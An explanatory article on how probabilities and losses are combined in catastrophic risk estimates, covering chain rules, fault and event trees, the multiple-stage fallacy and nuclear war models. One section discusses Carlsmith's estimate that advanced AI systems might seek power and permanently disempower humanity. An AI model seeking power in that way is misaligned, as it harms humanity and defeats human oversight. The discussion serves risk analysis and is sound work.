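# Adding up uncertain scenarios in estimates of catastrophic risk

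## What is being added up in an estimate of catastrophic risk?

An estimate of catastrophic risk is a numerical judgement of how likely a very large disaster is and how much harm it would do. Common subjects include nuclear war, a severe pandemic, a reactor meltdown and the loss of control over advanced AI. Most such disasters have happened rarely or never, so analysts cannot calculate a rate from past cases. Instead, they describe the ways the disaster could happen, divide each way into events small enough to judge, assign a probability to each event and combine the results. The final estimate may be a total probability ("a 6% chance this century") or an average loss in lives or money, and the two can give quite different impressions of the same hazard.

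### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

The usual account of the parts of a risk estimate comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, by the engineering consultants Kaplan and Garrick (1981). They held that a risk analysis has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible mishap gives a triplet of a scenario, a probability and a measure of damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) still starts from this definition when it applies the methods of older industries to AI.

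Kaplan and Garrick treat each line of the list as a category of scenarios, because an entry such as "pipe break" in a reactor study covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. Anyone who writes such a list has therefore grouped some possibilities together before adding anything up.

"Probability" also needs defining, because for a disaster without precedent it cannot mean an observed rate. Kaplan and Garrick use *frequency* for the result of repeated trials and *probability* for a degree of belief. To put degrees of belief on a scale, they imagine a blindfolded person drawing one coupon from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has that the coupon's number will be 632 or lower. Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow is as confident that it will win as that the coupon will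 be 632 or lower, even though the race will take place only once.

On this view, a probability depends on what the person giving it knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who would have called it perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, because he didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. They add that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. That standard is hard to meet for a risk like nuclear war, where there is little evidence and experts weigh it differently.

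### Steps, chains, routes and branches

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The usual notation for the probability of B given A is P(B | A). Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual that grew out of a course for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explain the idea with playing cards. Someone draws two cards from a full deck and does not put the first one back. The chance that the first card is an ace is 4 in 52. If it was an ace, only three aces remain among 51 cards, so the chance that the second is an ace too has fallen to 3 in 51. The probability of two aces is the product:

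P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 4/52 × 3/51 = 1/221

Accounts of how a disaster might unfold have the same form, and a few terms describe their parts:

- A *step* is one event in a sequence, with a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.
- A *chain* is a sequence of steps that must all happen for an outcome to occur. In a reactor, say, a pipe breaks, the emergency cooling does not start, and the operators fail to restore it in time.
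- A *route* is one complete way of reaching the catastrophe. A risk may have several, and a route may be a long chain or a single event that the analyst has not divided further.
- A *branch* is any part of a scenario tree that has its own probability, whether it is one route or a group of them.

The probabilities of the branches give a meaningful total only if the branches form a *partition*, a division of all the possibilities into branches that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The total is too high if branches overlap, because the shared part counts twice, and too low if the list has a gap. Kaplan and Garrick ask for categories that are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can both occur, and they end the list with an "other" category for whatever the analyst has failed to imagine. Kaplan (1997) later marked the set of triplets with a small "c", for "complete". A partition of the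 future also has to include the branch in which no catastrophe happens, which is usually the largest.

### Expected loss

Once every branch has a probability *p* and a loss *L*, multiplying the two and adding up the products gives the *expected loss*:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ = Σ pᵢLᵢ

The expected loss is an average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and may not equal the loss in any one of them. Its unit depends on the units of the probability and the loss. In TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an online engineering textbook, a probability per year times a damage in euros gives a risk in euros per year. Estimates of global catastrophe more often give one probability for a long period, such as a century, and count the loss in deaths. Two estimates are comparable only if they cover the same period and count the same kind of loss.

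Many engineers define risk as the product of probability and consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this definition was misleading because it equates a small chance of an enormous loss with a large chance of a modest one, and these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred a *risk curve*, which gives the probability that damage will reach or exceed each level. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes.

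The objection is a good reason not to report the expected loss alone, but a weaker reason not to calculate it. Someone choosing between two safety measures has to compare their effects, and the two risk curves can cross, so that neither measure is plainly safer. Kaplan and Garrick themselves show how to reduce a curve to a single number for such comparisons, but warn that this loses a great deal of information. It is sensible to show the probabilities and losses alongside their product.

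### Event trees and fault trees

Two kinds of diagram organise the branches, and they run in opposite directions.

An *event tree* runs forward from an initiating event, such as a break in a reactor's cooling pipe. It forks at each safety system or human response in turn, depending on whether that system or response works or fails. Each path from the start to a tip is a different course that the accident could take. Some paths end in a safe shutdown and others in damage to the core. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities at its forks, each conditional on the path so far.

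A *fault tree* runs back from the disaster. The analyst begins with an unwanted "top event" and works down through the combinations of faults that could produce it. Logical connectors called gates join the levels of the tree, and nearly all of the work falls to two types:

- At an *AND gate*, the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, a plant loses all its on-site direct-current power only if the first diesel generator, the second diesel generator and the battery all fail.
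- At an *OR gate*, the event above occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs. A valve has failed closed if a hardware fault closed it, or a human error did, or a test did.

The gates also differ in how their inputs relate to the output. Vesely and colleagues stress that the inputs to an AND gate together cause the output, whereas the inputs to an OR gate are only more specific descriptions of it. For example, "valve closed by human error" is one kind of "valve closed", not a cause of it. In terms of chains and routes, an AND gate joins the steps that a single route needs, and an OR gate lists the routes. When the inputs to an AND gate affect one another, the handbook also requires the analyst to define each input conditional on the ones before it, which is the same condition that makes an event a step in a chain.

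Practitioners commonly use event trees and fault trees together. Touzet and colleagues describe the typical arrangement, in which an event tree sets out the sequence that follows an initiating event, and fault trees supply the failure probabilities of the safety systems along it. For example, the probability at a fork labelled "emergency power fails" might come from the fault tree with the two generators and the battery. Either diagram can leave out something the analyst didn't think of. Vesely and colleagues say that a fault tree covers only the faults its author considers most credible.

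*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of both trees to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1972, Rasmussen planned to calculate probabilities for a very large number of chains of component failures and combine them into an overall accident risk, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

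Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, describes the study's rough reception in a short history also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticized some of the calculations and an executive summary that left out how uncertain the probabilities were. The commission accepted the criticism. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The accident revived interest in the method but did not vindicate the study's totals, since a single accident can show that a sequence of failures is possible but provides little evidence of its probability.

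### An invented example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a catastrophe could happen within some fixed period by any of 22 routes, and that at most one of them can occur.

Route A is a chain of three steps. The first has a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 if the first has happened, and the third 0.2 if both have. The whole route therefore has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. Route B is a single event with a probability of 1%. The other twenty routes, C1 to C20, each have a probability of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, and together they come to 1%. Routes A and B would each kill 1 billion people. Any one of the C routes would kill 8 billion, which is roughly everyone.

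| Branch | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4% | 1 billion | 40 million |
| Route B | 1% | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Routes C1 to C20 together | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| No catastrophe | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| All branches | 100% | | 130 million |

The total probability of catastrophe is 6%. A fault tree of the example has "catastrophe" at the top and an OR gate with 22 inputs beneath it. An AND gate under the input for route A joins that route's three steps. An event tree for route A has four tips. The chain stops at the first step with a probability of 0.5, at the second with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and at the third with 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, and it runs to the end with 0.04. These probabilities add up to 1, as they should in an event tree. Routes B and C1 to C20 lie somewhere within the 96% of cases in which route A is not completed.

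The two totals rank the branches differently. Route A has two-thirds of the probability of catastrophe, so someone who wanted only to make a catastrophe less likely would look there first. Together, the C routes have a sixth of the probability but account for 80 million of the 130 million expected deaths, a little over 60%. A single C route accounts for only 4 million, a tenth of route A's figure and less than half of route B's.

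The figure of 130 million also illustrates Kaplan and Garrick's complaint, because in none of the branches do 130 million people die. A hazard with a 13% chance of killing 1 billion people, and no chance of killing more, would have the same expected loss. The risk curve shows the difference between the two cases. In the invented example, the chance of at least 1 billion deaths is 6% and the chance of 8 billion is 1%. For the other hazard, those chances are 13% and zero.

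All of these sums treat the inputs as exactly known, which no real estimate can do, and even then they leave three questions open. The first is whether the probabilities in a chain are conditional. The 4% for route A is right only if 0.4 and 0.2 are conditional on the steps before them, and a forecaster who judged each step in isolation might have written down other numbers. The second is whether entering the C routes as twenty lines of 0.05% rather than one line of 1% changes the total. The third is which branches can be dropped. An analyst who ignored every branch below 0.1% would keep the C routes if they were entered as one line, but would lose all of them, along with most of the expected deaths, if they were entered as twenty.

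## How do the probabilities along a chain of steps combine?

The 4% for route A in the invented example came from the *chain rule* of probability, which extends the calculation for two aces to any number of steps. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps because it measures a share of only the cases in which those steps happened. P(B | A) is the share of cases with A that also have B, and P(C | A and B) is the share of cases with both A and B that also have C. The rule is exact whether or not the steps influence one another.

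Multiplying P(A), P(B) and P(C), each judged on its own, is safe if the steps are *independent*, meaning that learning that some of them have happened does not change the probability of the others. Doing this when the steps are not independent is a common mistake. Suppose the third step of route A has a probability of 0.1 overall, but 0.2 when the first two steps have happened. A forecaster who judged it in isolation would use 0.1 and get 2% for the route instead of the correct 4%.

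### Steps with a common cause

A *common cause* is a shared condition that makes several steps more likely together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust, and nobody knows which. A catastrophe requires three steps, each with a probability of 0.9 in the fragile world and 0.1 in the robust one.

Judged alone, every step has a probability of 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The true figure is the average of the two worlds' totals:

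0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 36.5%

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates after each step. The first step is nine times as likely in a fragile world, so if it happens, the world is probably fragile, and the second step is much more likely than it seemed at the start.

| Step | Probability judged alone | Chance that the world is fragile, given the earlier steps | Probability given the earlier steps |
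|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| All three | 12.5% | | 36.5% |

The gap widens as the chain gets longer. With six such steps, the product of the separate figures is 1.6%, while the true probability is 26.6%, about 17 times as high.

The steps in this example are dependent only because each one is evidence about which world the forecaster is in. No step causes another, and if the forecaster knew which world it was, the steps would be independent. When a probability is a degree of belief, this kind of dependence matters as much as physical dependence.

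Before the 2020 US presidential election, the analysts Rachel Bitecofer and Sam Epstein gave Donald Trump a 0.5% chance of re-election. According to the Washington Examiner's *Election experts say Trump is 99.5% likely to lose*, they estimated his chances in each state from polls and demographic data and then multiplied them. The article illustrates the method with seven states that Trump might have needed to win. Seven 50% chances multiplied together give 0.8%. But polls in different states can be wrong for the same reason. In 2016, an undetected polling error understated Trump's support in key states by two to six percentage points (Quanta Magazine, 2016). An error like that affects many states at once, so a candidate who does surprisingly well in one of them will probably do well in the others. Trump's loss in 2020 does not show that the calculation was right, because he would also have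 been likely to lose if the odds against him had been far less extreme.

Dependence between steps can also lower the combined probability. An early accident may frighten governments into stricter rules, which makes the next step towards disaster less likely than it looked in isolation. Multiplying the separate probabilities would then overstate the risk.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

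Sometimes a forecaster has a probability for each step on its own and no idea how the steps are related. The total still has limits, known as the Fréchet bounds. It cannot exceed the probability of the least likely step, because every step has to happen. It also cannot fall below 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that the individual steps fail, or below zero if that sum is more than 1. For steps with separate probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

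max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n steps) ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ

For the three steps at 0.5, the total could lie anywhere from 0 to 50%. It would be 50% if the steps always happened together, and zero if two of them could never both happen. For six steps, the range depends heavily on how likely each one is:

| Separate probability of each of six steps | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
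|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 26% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 0.98 | 88% | 89% | 98% |

A forecaster who knows little about how the steps depend on each other can still get a useful answer if every step is nearly certain, but if the steps are close to even bets, their separate probabilities barely constrain the probability of the whole chain.

Knowing something about how the steps depend on each other can narrow the range. If each step is at least as likely after the earlier steps as it was on its own, the probability of the whole chain is at least the product of the separate figures. For the three steps at 0.5, the total would then be between 12.5% and 50%, which includes the 36.5% from the two-worlds example. If each factor is already conditional on all the earlier steps, the product is the exact total and no bounds are needed.

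### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out a much-discussed chain of conditional steps. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, people will lose control of AI systems that then take power from humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential).

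Carlsmith calls these systems APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power would allow them to do. The probability of each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

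| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
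| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit every premise. But his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he used low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

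In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He gave no new figures for the individual premises in his notes on the revision, but fairly modest increases would be enough to produce that result. Adding ten percentage points to each of premises 2 to 5 brings the product to 10.4%.

In his comments on each premise, he tries to take the earlier ones as given. He thinks premise 4 becomes much more probable if premises 2 and 3 are true, because people are then probably building systems that are tempting to deploy and would seek power if deployed. For premise 5, he notes that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the disempowerment of humanity. But he adds that a world where AI systems have already done that much damage is in serious trouble.

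Carlsmith also thinks that dependence between stages can lower the risk. Serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans, so damage at one stage might help to prevent damage at the next. His 40% for premise 5 is a judgement about which of these effects is stronger. Other reviewers and forecasters have given their own probabilities for the same premises, which raises the separate problem of combining their estimates.

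### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, calls a common misuse of such chains the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and arrives at a very low total. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky in his report and lists three ways in which a many-step argument can mislead:

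- Forecasters may not update enough on the earlier steps, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are.
- They may be reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so that each extra step pulls the total down.
- The conclusion may come true even if one of the steps does not happen, because the step was never really required.

The standard example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the editor of the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 he described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee for president, and gave him a 2% chance of doing so, but Trump won the nomination. Silver says in the passage reproduced in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) that the figure comes from assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying those six chances gives about 1.6%.

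An improbable event can happen without the forecast being wrong, as Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out about this case. Silver nevertheless came to think he had made a mistake. He wrote in 2016 that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate" (quoted in the MetaFilter thread *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016). According to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, Silver thought the biggest problem was that the early figures had no formal statistical model behind them and were "subjective odds" turned into percentages.

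Silver's 50% figures were conditional in form, since a candidate can survive a stage only after reaching it. But he used 50% for every stage, when the figure should have risen with each one survived. Surviving five stages at supposedly even odds is good reason to think that a candidate is stronger than he looked.

A second invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance. Judged alone, each stage still gives him a 50% chance, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But the conditional probabilities rise with each stage: 0.50, 0.58, 0.68, 0.77, 0.83 and 0.87. Their product is 11%, which is about seven times the product of six 50% chances and within the range Silver later found reasonable.

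Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* likewise criticises FiveThirtyEight for committing itself to the six-stage theory. It argues that Trump could be recognised as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. FiveThirtyEight did revise its view, but slowly. Morris reports that Silver still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance in early January.

Even small errors matter if they are all in the same direction. If six steps each have a probability of 0.9, the total is 53%. A forecaster who puts each step at 0.8 gets 26%, about half the correct total. Someone who never goes above 0.95, however strong the evidence, cannot give a chain of 14 steps a total above 49%. Random errors in both directions would partly cancel, but errors caused by a general reluctance to sound certain would not.

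Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, and Soares worries that it reflects the form of the argument more than the evidence about AI.

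In his view, the later probabilities in a chain should often be extreme. If the first few stages that somebody named in advance have already happened, some underlying force is probably making the remaining stages likely as well. He thinks Silver overlooked such a force.

### How much of the objection holds

If each factor is the right conditional probability, the product is right too, however many factors there are. The objection does not refute this, and Soares does not claim that it does. If the factors are too low, the forecaster has to find out which ones and why, and cannot do so from the length of the chain.

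Carlsmith points out that avoiding chains altogether can also mislead, because an argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. In his replies to Soares he gives the example of a prediction that, next New Year's Day, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several unlikely events, and anyone judging it should separate them. The same is true, less obviously, of a detailed forecast of how some technology will develop over the next five years. Whether an argument has this form depends on its subject matter, so no rule about the number of steps can settle it.

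Carlsmith also restated his argument with three premises instead of six to see whether the total changed. The three probabilities are 65%, 35% and 20%, and their product is 4.6%. If his numbers had simply followed the halving pattern, the shorter argument would have given a much higher total than the longer one. The similar totals are some evidence that the six-step form did not produce the 5%, but the evidence is weak because Carlsmith had tried to make the two versions consistent. The shorter version also drops the requirement for strong incentives, so its total should be at least as high as the longer version's 5.1%, but Carlsmith regards differences this small as noise.

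He wrote the argument in negated form as well, asking at each stage whether things would turn out fine. With the three-premise figures, the chance of avoiding this catastrophe is:

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 95.4%

This figure is 100% minus 4.6%, calculated from the same inputs, each restated as the probability of the opposite outcome. Carlsmith wanted to help readers who give every claim a low probability because scepticism feels virtuous, and the new wording might help them. It does not answer Soares's point that catastrophe still requires every step to go wrong. Moderate probabilities at each step therefore still favour survival.

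Soares proposes a different test, in which survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several conditions to hold at once. Suppose that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers respond to it seriously and competently. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares does not endorse, then give a 22.5% chance of survival. The comparison shows that moderate probabilities can make the outcome with fewer requirements look much more likely. But Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without all three conditions, for example if a less competent research community faced an easy version of the problem. The objection that some steps are not really required therefore applies to Soares's chain as much as to Carlsmith's.

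The argument about updating is the strongest. The two-worlds example shows that updating too little can make the total several times too low even when each separate judgement is sound, and Silver's forecast seems to be a real case of this. Carlsmith suggests estimating the shared factor explicitly. If Trump's chances really depended on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should assign that a probability and estimate the later stages separately for each possibility.

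Carlsmith considers whether a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, or general incompetence in civilisation's response, could affect several of his premises at once. He sees little direct connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon powerful AI arrives. He adds that the premises could still be connected through the forecaster's beliefs, because learning that Yudkowsky had been right about one would be a reason to trust him on the others. None of this shows that Carlsmith's conditional probabilities are too low, since he had already allowed for some dependence and some of it would lower them.

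There is less evidence that people are reluctant to give high probabilities, though Soares provides a small, candid example. He gave Carlsmith's three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He then guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower total, and his answers of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% came to 69%. The two totals should have been the same, because he was certain that there would be strong incentives to build the systems and that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Dividing the argument further lowered his total by about eight percentage points, even though he was watching for the effect.

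One person's quick estimates, given to the nearest 5%, are not enough to establish how common the bias is. Rounding may explain part of the gap, since two steps with a joint probability of 0.95 need about 0.975 each, and the nearest permitted values are 0.95 and 1. A forecaster can still use the exercise as a quick check on any chain, by joining two neighbouring steps, judging the pair directly and comparing the answer with the product of the two separate figures. If the answer and the product differ, at least one of the judgements needs another look.

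The complaint that some steps are optional is correct, but it is about what the product measures. Carlsmith's 5.1% may be the right probability that all six premises hold, though as he says, it is only a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Premises 4 to 6 are harder to avoid, because almost any scenario in which AI takes over includes enormous damage and the loss of human control.

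Carlsmith doubts that scenarios outside his premises account for anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI, while Soares cites such scenarios as one reason his own estimate is higher than 77%. Each of these scenarios is a separate route to catastrophe, so its probability should be added to the total rather than included by changing the probabilities within the chain.

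## How do separate routes add up, and does grouping them change the sum?

An analyst can get the correct total by adding the probabilities of separate routes only if no two of them can occur together. In the invented example, at most one of the 22 routes could occur, so adding 4%, 1% and 1% gave the correct total of 6%. Many real routes to disaster can occur together, and adding their probabilities then gives a total that is too high.

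### Rules for combining routes

If two routes are mutually exclusive, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

If both can happen, the sum counts every case with both of them twice, and subtracting those cases once corrects it:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

This rule is called *inclusion-exclusion*, and it extends to any number of routes. With three, a case in which all of them happen appears three times in the sum. Subtracting the three pairs removes it three times, so the analyst has to add it back:

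P(at least one of three) = sum of the three separate probabilities − sum of the probabilities of the three pairs + P(all three)

If the routes are independent, it is quicker to work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract that from 1:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Basic concepts* uses dice to show how adding probabilities can fail. The chance of rolling at least one six is 31% with two dice and 67% with six dice. Adding 1/6 for each die instead gives 1/3 for two dice and 100% for six.

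An analyst who has no idea how the routes overlap can still put limits on the total:

the largest of p₁ to pₙ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ (or 1, if the sum is more than 1)

The total equals the lower limit if the less likely routes occur only when the most likely one does, and it equals the sum if no two routes can occur together. If we also know the probability of each pair of routes occurring together, subtracting all the pair probabilities from the sum gives another lower limit. This works because the sum counts a case with k routes k times and the subtraction removes it k(k − 1)/2 times, leaving it counted at most once.

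| Routes | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 10% each | 10% | 41% | 50% |
| Twenty at 0.05% each | 0.05% | 0.995% | 1% |

Adding the probabilities of rare, independent routes gives almost exactly the probability that at least one occurs. The blog post *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* illustrates this with two independent events, each with probability p. The probability of at least one is 2p − p², so adding them overstates it by p². If each has a 10% chance, the sum is 20% and the true probability is 19%. If each has a 0.05% chance, the error is only 0.000025 of a percentage point. The post uses the same reasoning to explain why people can safely add micromorts, each of which is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

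Even when each route is rare, adding their probabilities can overstate the total if the routes have a common cause. If a single condition set off all twenty of the rare routes together, the total would be 0.05%, a twentieth of the sum. A common cause makes it more likely that all the steps in a chain happen but less likely that at least one of several routes does, because the bad events cluster in the same futures. In the example of the fragile and robust worlds, the common cause raised the chance of all three steps from 12.5% to 36.5%. If any one of the three were enough for disaster, the common cause would lower the chance of disaster from 87.5% to 63.5%.

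### Why grouping leaves the total unchanged

Suppose that branches 1 to k are part of a partition, and an analyst merges them into a single branch G. The merged branch gets the sum of their probabilities, and its loss is their average loss, weighted by probability:

p_G = p₁ + … + pₖ

L_G = (p₁L₁ + … + pₖLₖ) / p_G

Multiplying p_G by L_G gives p₁L₁ + … + pₖLₖ, which is what the separate branches contributed to the expected loss. The other branches stay the same, so neither the total probability nor the expected loss changes. The proof also works in reverse, so an analyst can split a branch into any number of parts without changing either total if the parts' probabilities add up to the original probability and their probability-weighted average loss equals the original loss.

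In the invented example, routes C1 to C20 give the same 80 million expected deaths whether they are listed as twenty lines of 0.05% or one line of 1%, so the number of lines doesn't indicate how large the risk is.

Insurance supervisors in Switzerland combine scenarios in a similar way. Haier and Pfeiffer (2012), writing from the country's financial regulator, describe the method in *Scenarios and their Aggregation in the Regulatory Risk Measurement Environment*. The supervisor gives each stress scenario a probability. These probabilities must add up to no more than 1, and the insurer's ordinary forecast of its capital gets the remaining weight. With three scenarios at 1% each, the ordinary forecast would have a weight of 97%. Each scenario contributes a whole distribution of possible results, centred on a worse outcome, instead of a single average.

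Keeping the distributions preserves information that a merged branch loses. Grouping protects the expected loss but not the risk curve.

### Groups with the wrong loss

Suppose one branch has a 0.9% probability and would kill 1 million people, and another has a 0.1% probability and would kill 8 billion. Their expected losses are 9,000 and 8 million deaths, so the total is about 8 million. An analyst who merges them into one branch with a 1% probability has to choose a loss for it, and two natural choices are badly wrong.

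| Loss given to the merged branch | Expected deaths | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted mean: 801 million | 8 million | None |
| Simple average of the two severities: 4 billion | 40 million | 5 times too high |
| Most likely severity: 1 million | 10,000 | 800 times too low |

The last mistake is the easiest to make, because describing a category by its typical member sounds reasonable. The heading "pandemics", for example, brings to mind an outbreak of ordinary severity, but nearly all the expected deaths may come from a rare kind of pandemic.

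Even the correct mean can mislead someone who uses it for another purpose. A reader who sees a single branch of 801 million deaths could conclude that there is no chance of more than a billion, when that chance is 0.1%. The mean also has to be recalculated if the relative probabilities of the outcomes in the group change. Suppose a new policy halves the chance of the worse outcome, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The correct expected loss falls to about 4 million. An analyst who lowers the group's probability from 1% to 0.95% but leaves the mean at 801 million will report 7.6 million and miss most of the policy's benefit.

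Averaging the conditions instead of the losses causes a similar error. If a city's flood wall holds back 3 metres of water, floods of 1 metre and 5 metres have an average height of 3 metres, which does no damage, but the average damage is above zero because the 5-metre flood gets over the wall. Haier and Pfeiffer make a related point that, for an insurer, applying a scenario to interest rates and share prices need not give the same result as applying its estimated effect directly to the company's capital, because losses do not generally add up in a simple way.

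### Overlaps and double counting

The grouping proof assumes a partition, but the items in lists of dangers often overlap. Suppose someone lists "a regional war turns nuclear" at 3% and "a false alarm leads to a nuclear launch" at 2%, and half of the false-alarm cases happen during a regional war that turns nuclear. The sum is 5%, but the chance of at least one is 4%. Merging the two into "nuclear war, 5%" keeps the error and makes it harder to find. The analyst can avoid the error by redefining the second item as "a false alarm leads to a launch without a regional nuclear war", with a probability of 1%.

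If two disasters can both happen and would kill different people, their expected deaths add up exactly, even though their probabilities do not. This is because a future with both disasters contains both sets of deaths. The sum is too high only if some of the same people would die in either disaster. For disasters that would kill nearly everyone, that overlap is almost complete. For example, two independent routes that each have a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people have a combined expected loss of 1.52 billion deaths, not 1.6 billion.

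One way to build a partition is to ask a series of questions, each dividing the remaining cases. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, uses such a decision tree to arrange six types of risk. One type covers harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible. The other five depend on what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions.

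*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios by who intended to kill: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or no one. These five categories cover every case, but they could overlap. If a state and an AI system both meant to kill, an analyst assigning probabilities would need a rule for which category to put that case in.

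### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum, de Neufville and Barrett tried to include every important way one state might attack another with nuclear weapons. They arrived at 14 scenarios in two groups.

In six of the fourteen scenarios, a state knowingly launches a nuclear first strike. Each begins with a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and escalates either by leaders' choice or against their wishes. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack and launches what it thinks is retaliation. Four of these begin with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a research rocket launch, a human error or a technical fault.

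The model uses *rates*, meaning the average number of events per year:

λ_NW = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

Here λ_NW is the rate of nuclear war. λ_T is the rate of events that could provoke an intentional first strike, and P_T is the chance that such an event leads to one. λ_F is the rate of false beliefs of being under attack, and P_F is the chance that such a belief leads to a launch. Each product is a short chain, and the plus sign joins the routes. If the rate λ stays constant, the probability of at least one event in t years is:

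P = 1 − e^(−λt)

A rate of 0.1 events per year gives a 9.5% chance of at least one event in a year and a 63.2% chance in a decade. Adding two rates before converting them to a probability gives the same result as the rule for independent routes, because e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t) is the product of the two chances that nothing happens. The total probability can therefore never exceed 100%.

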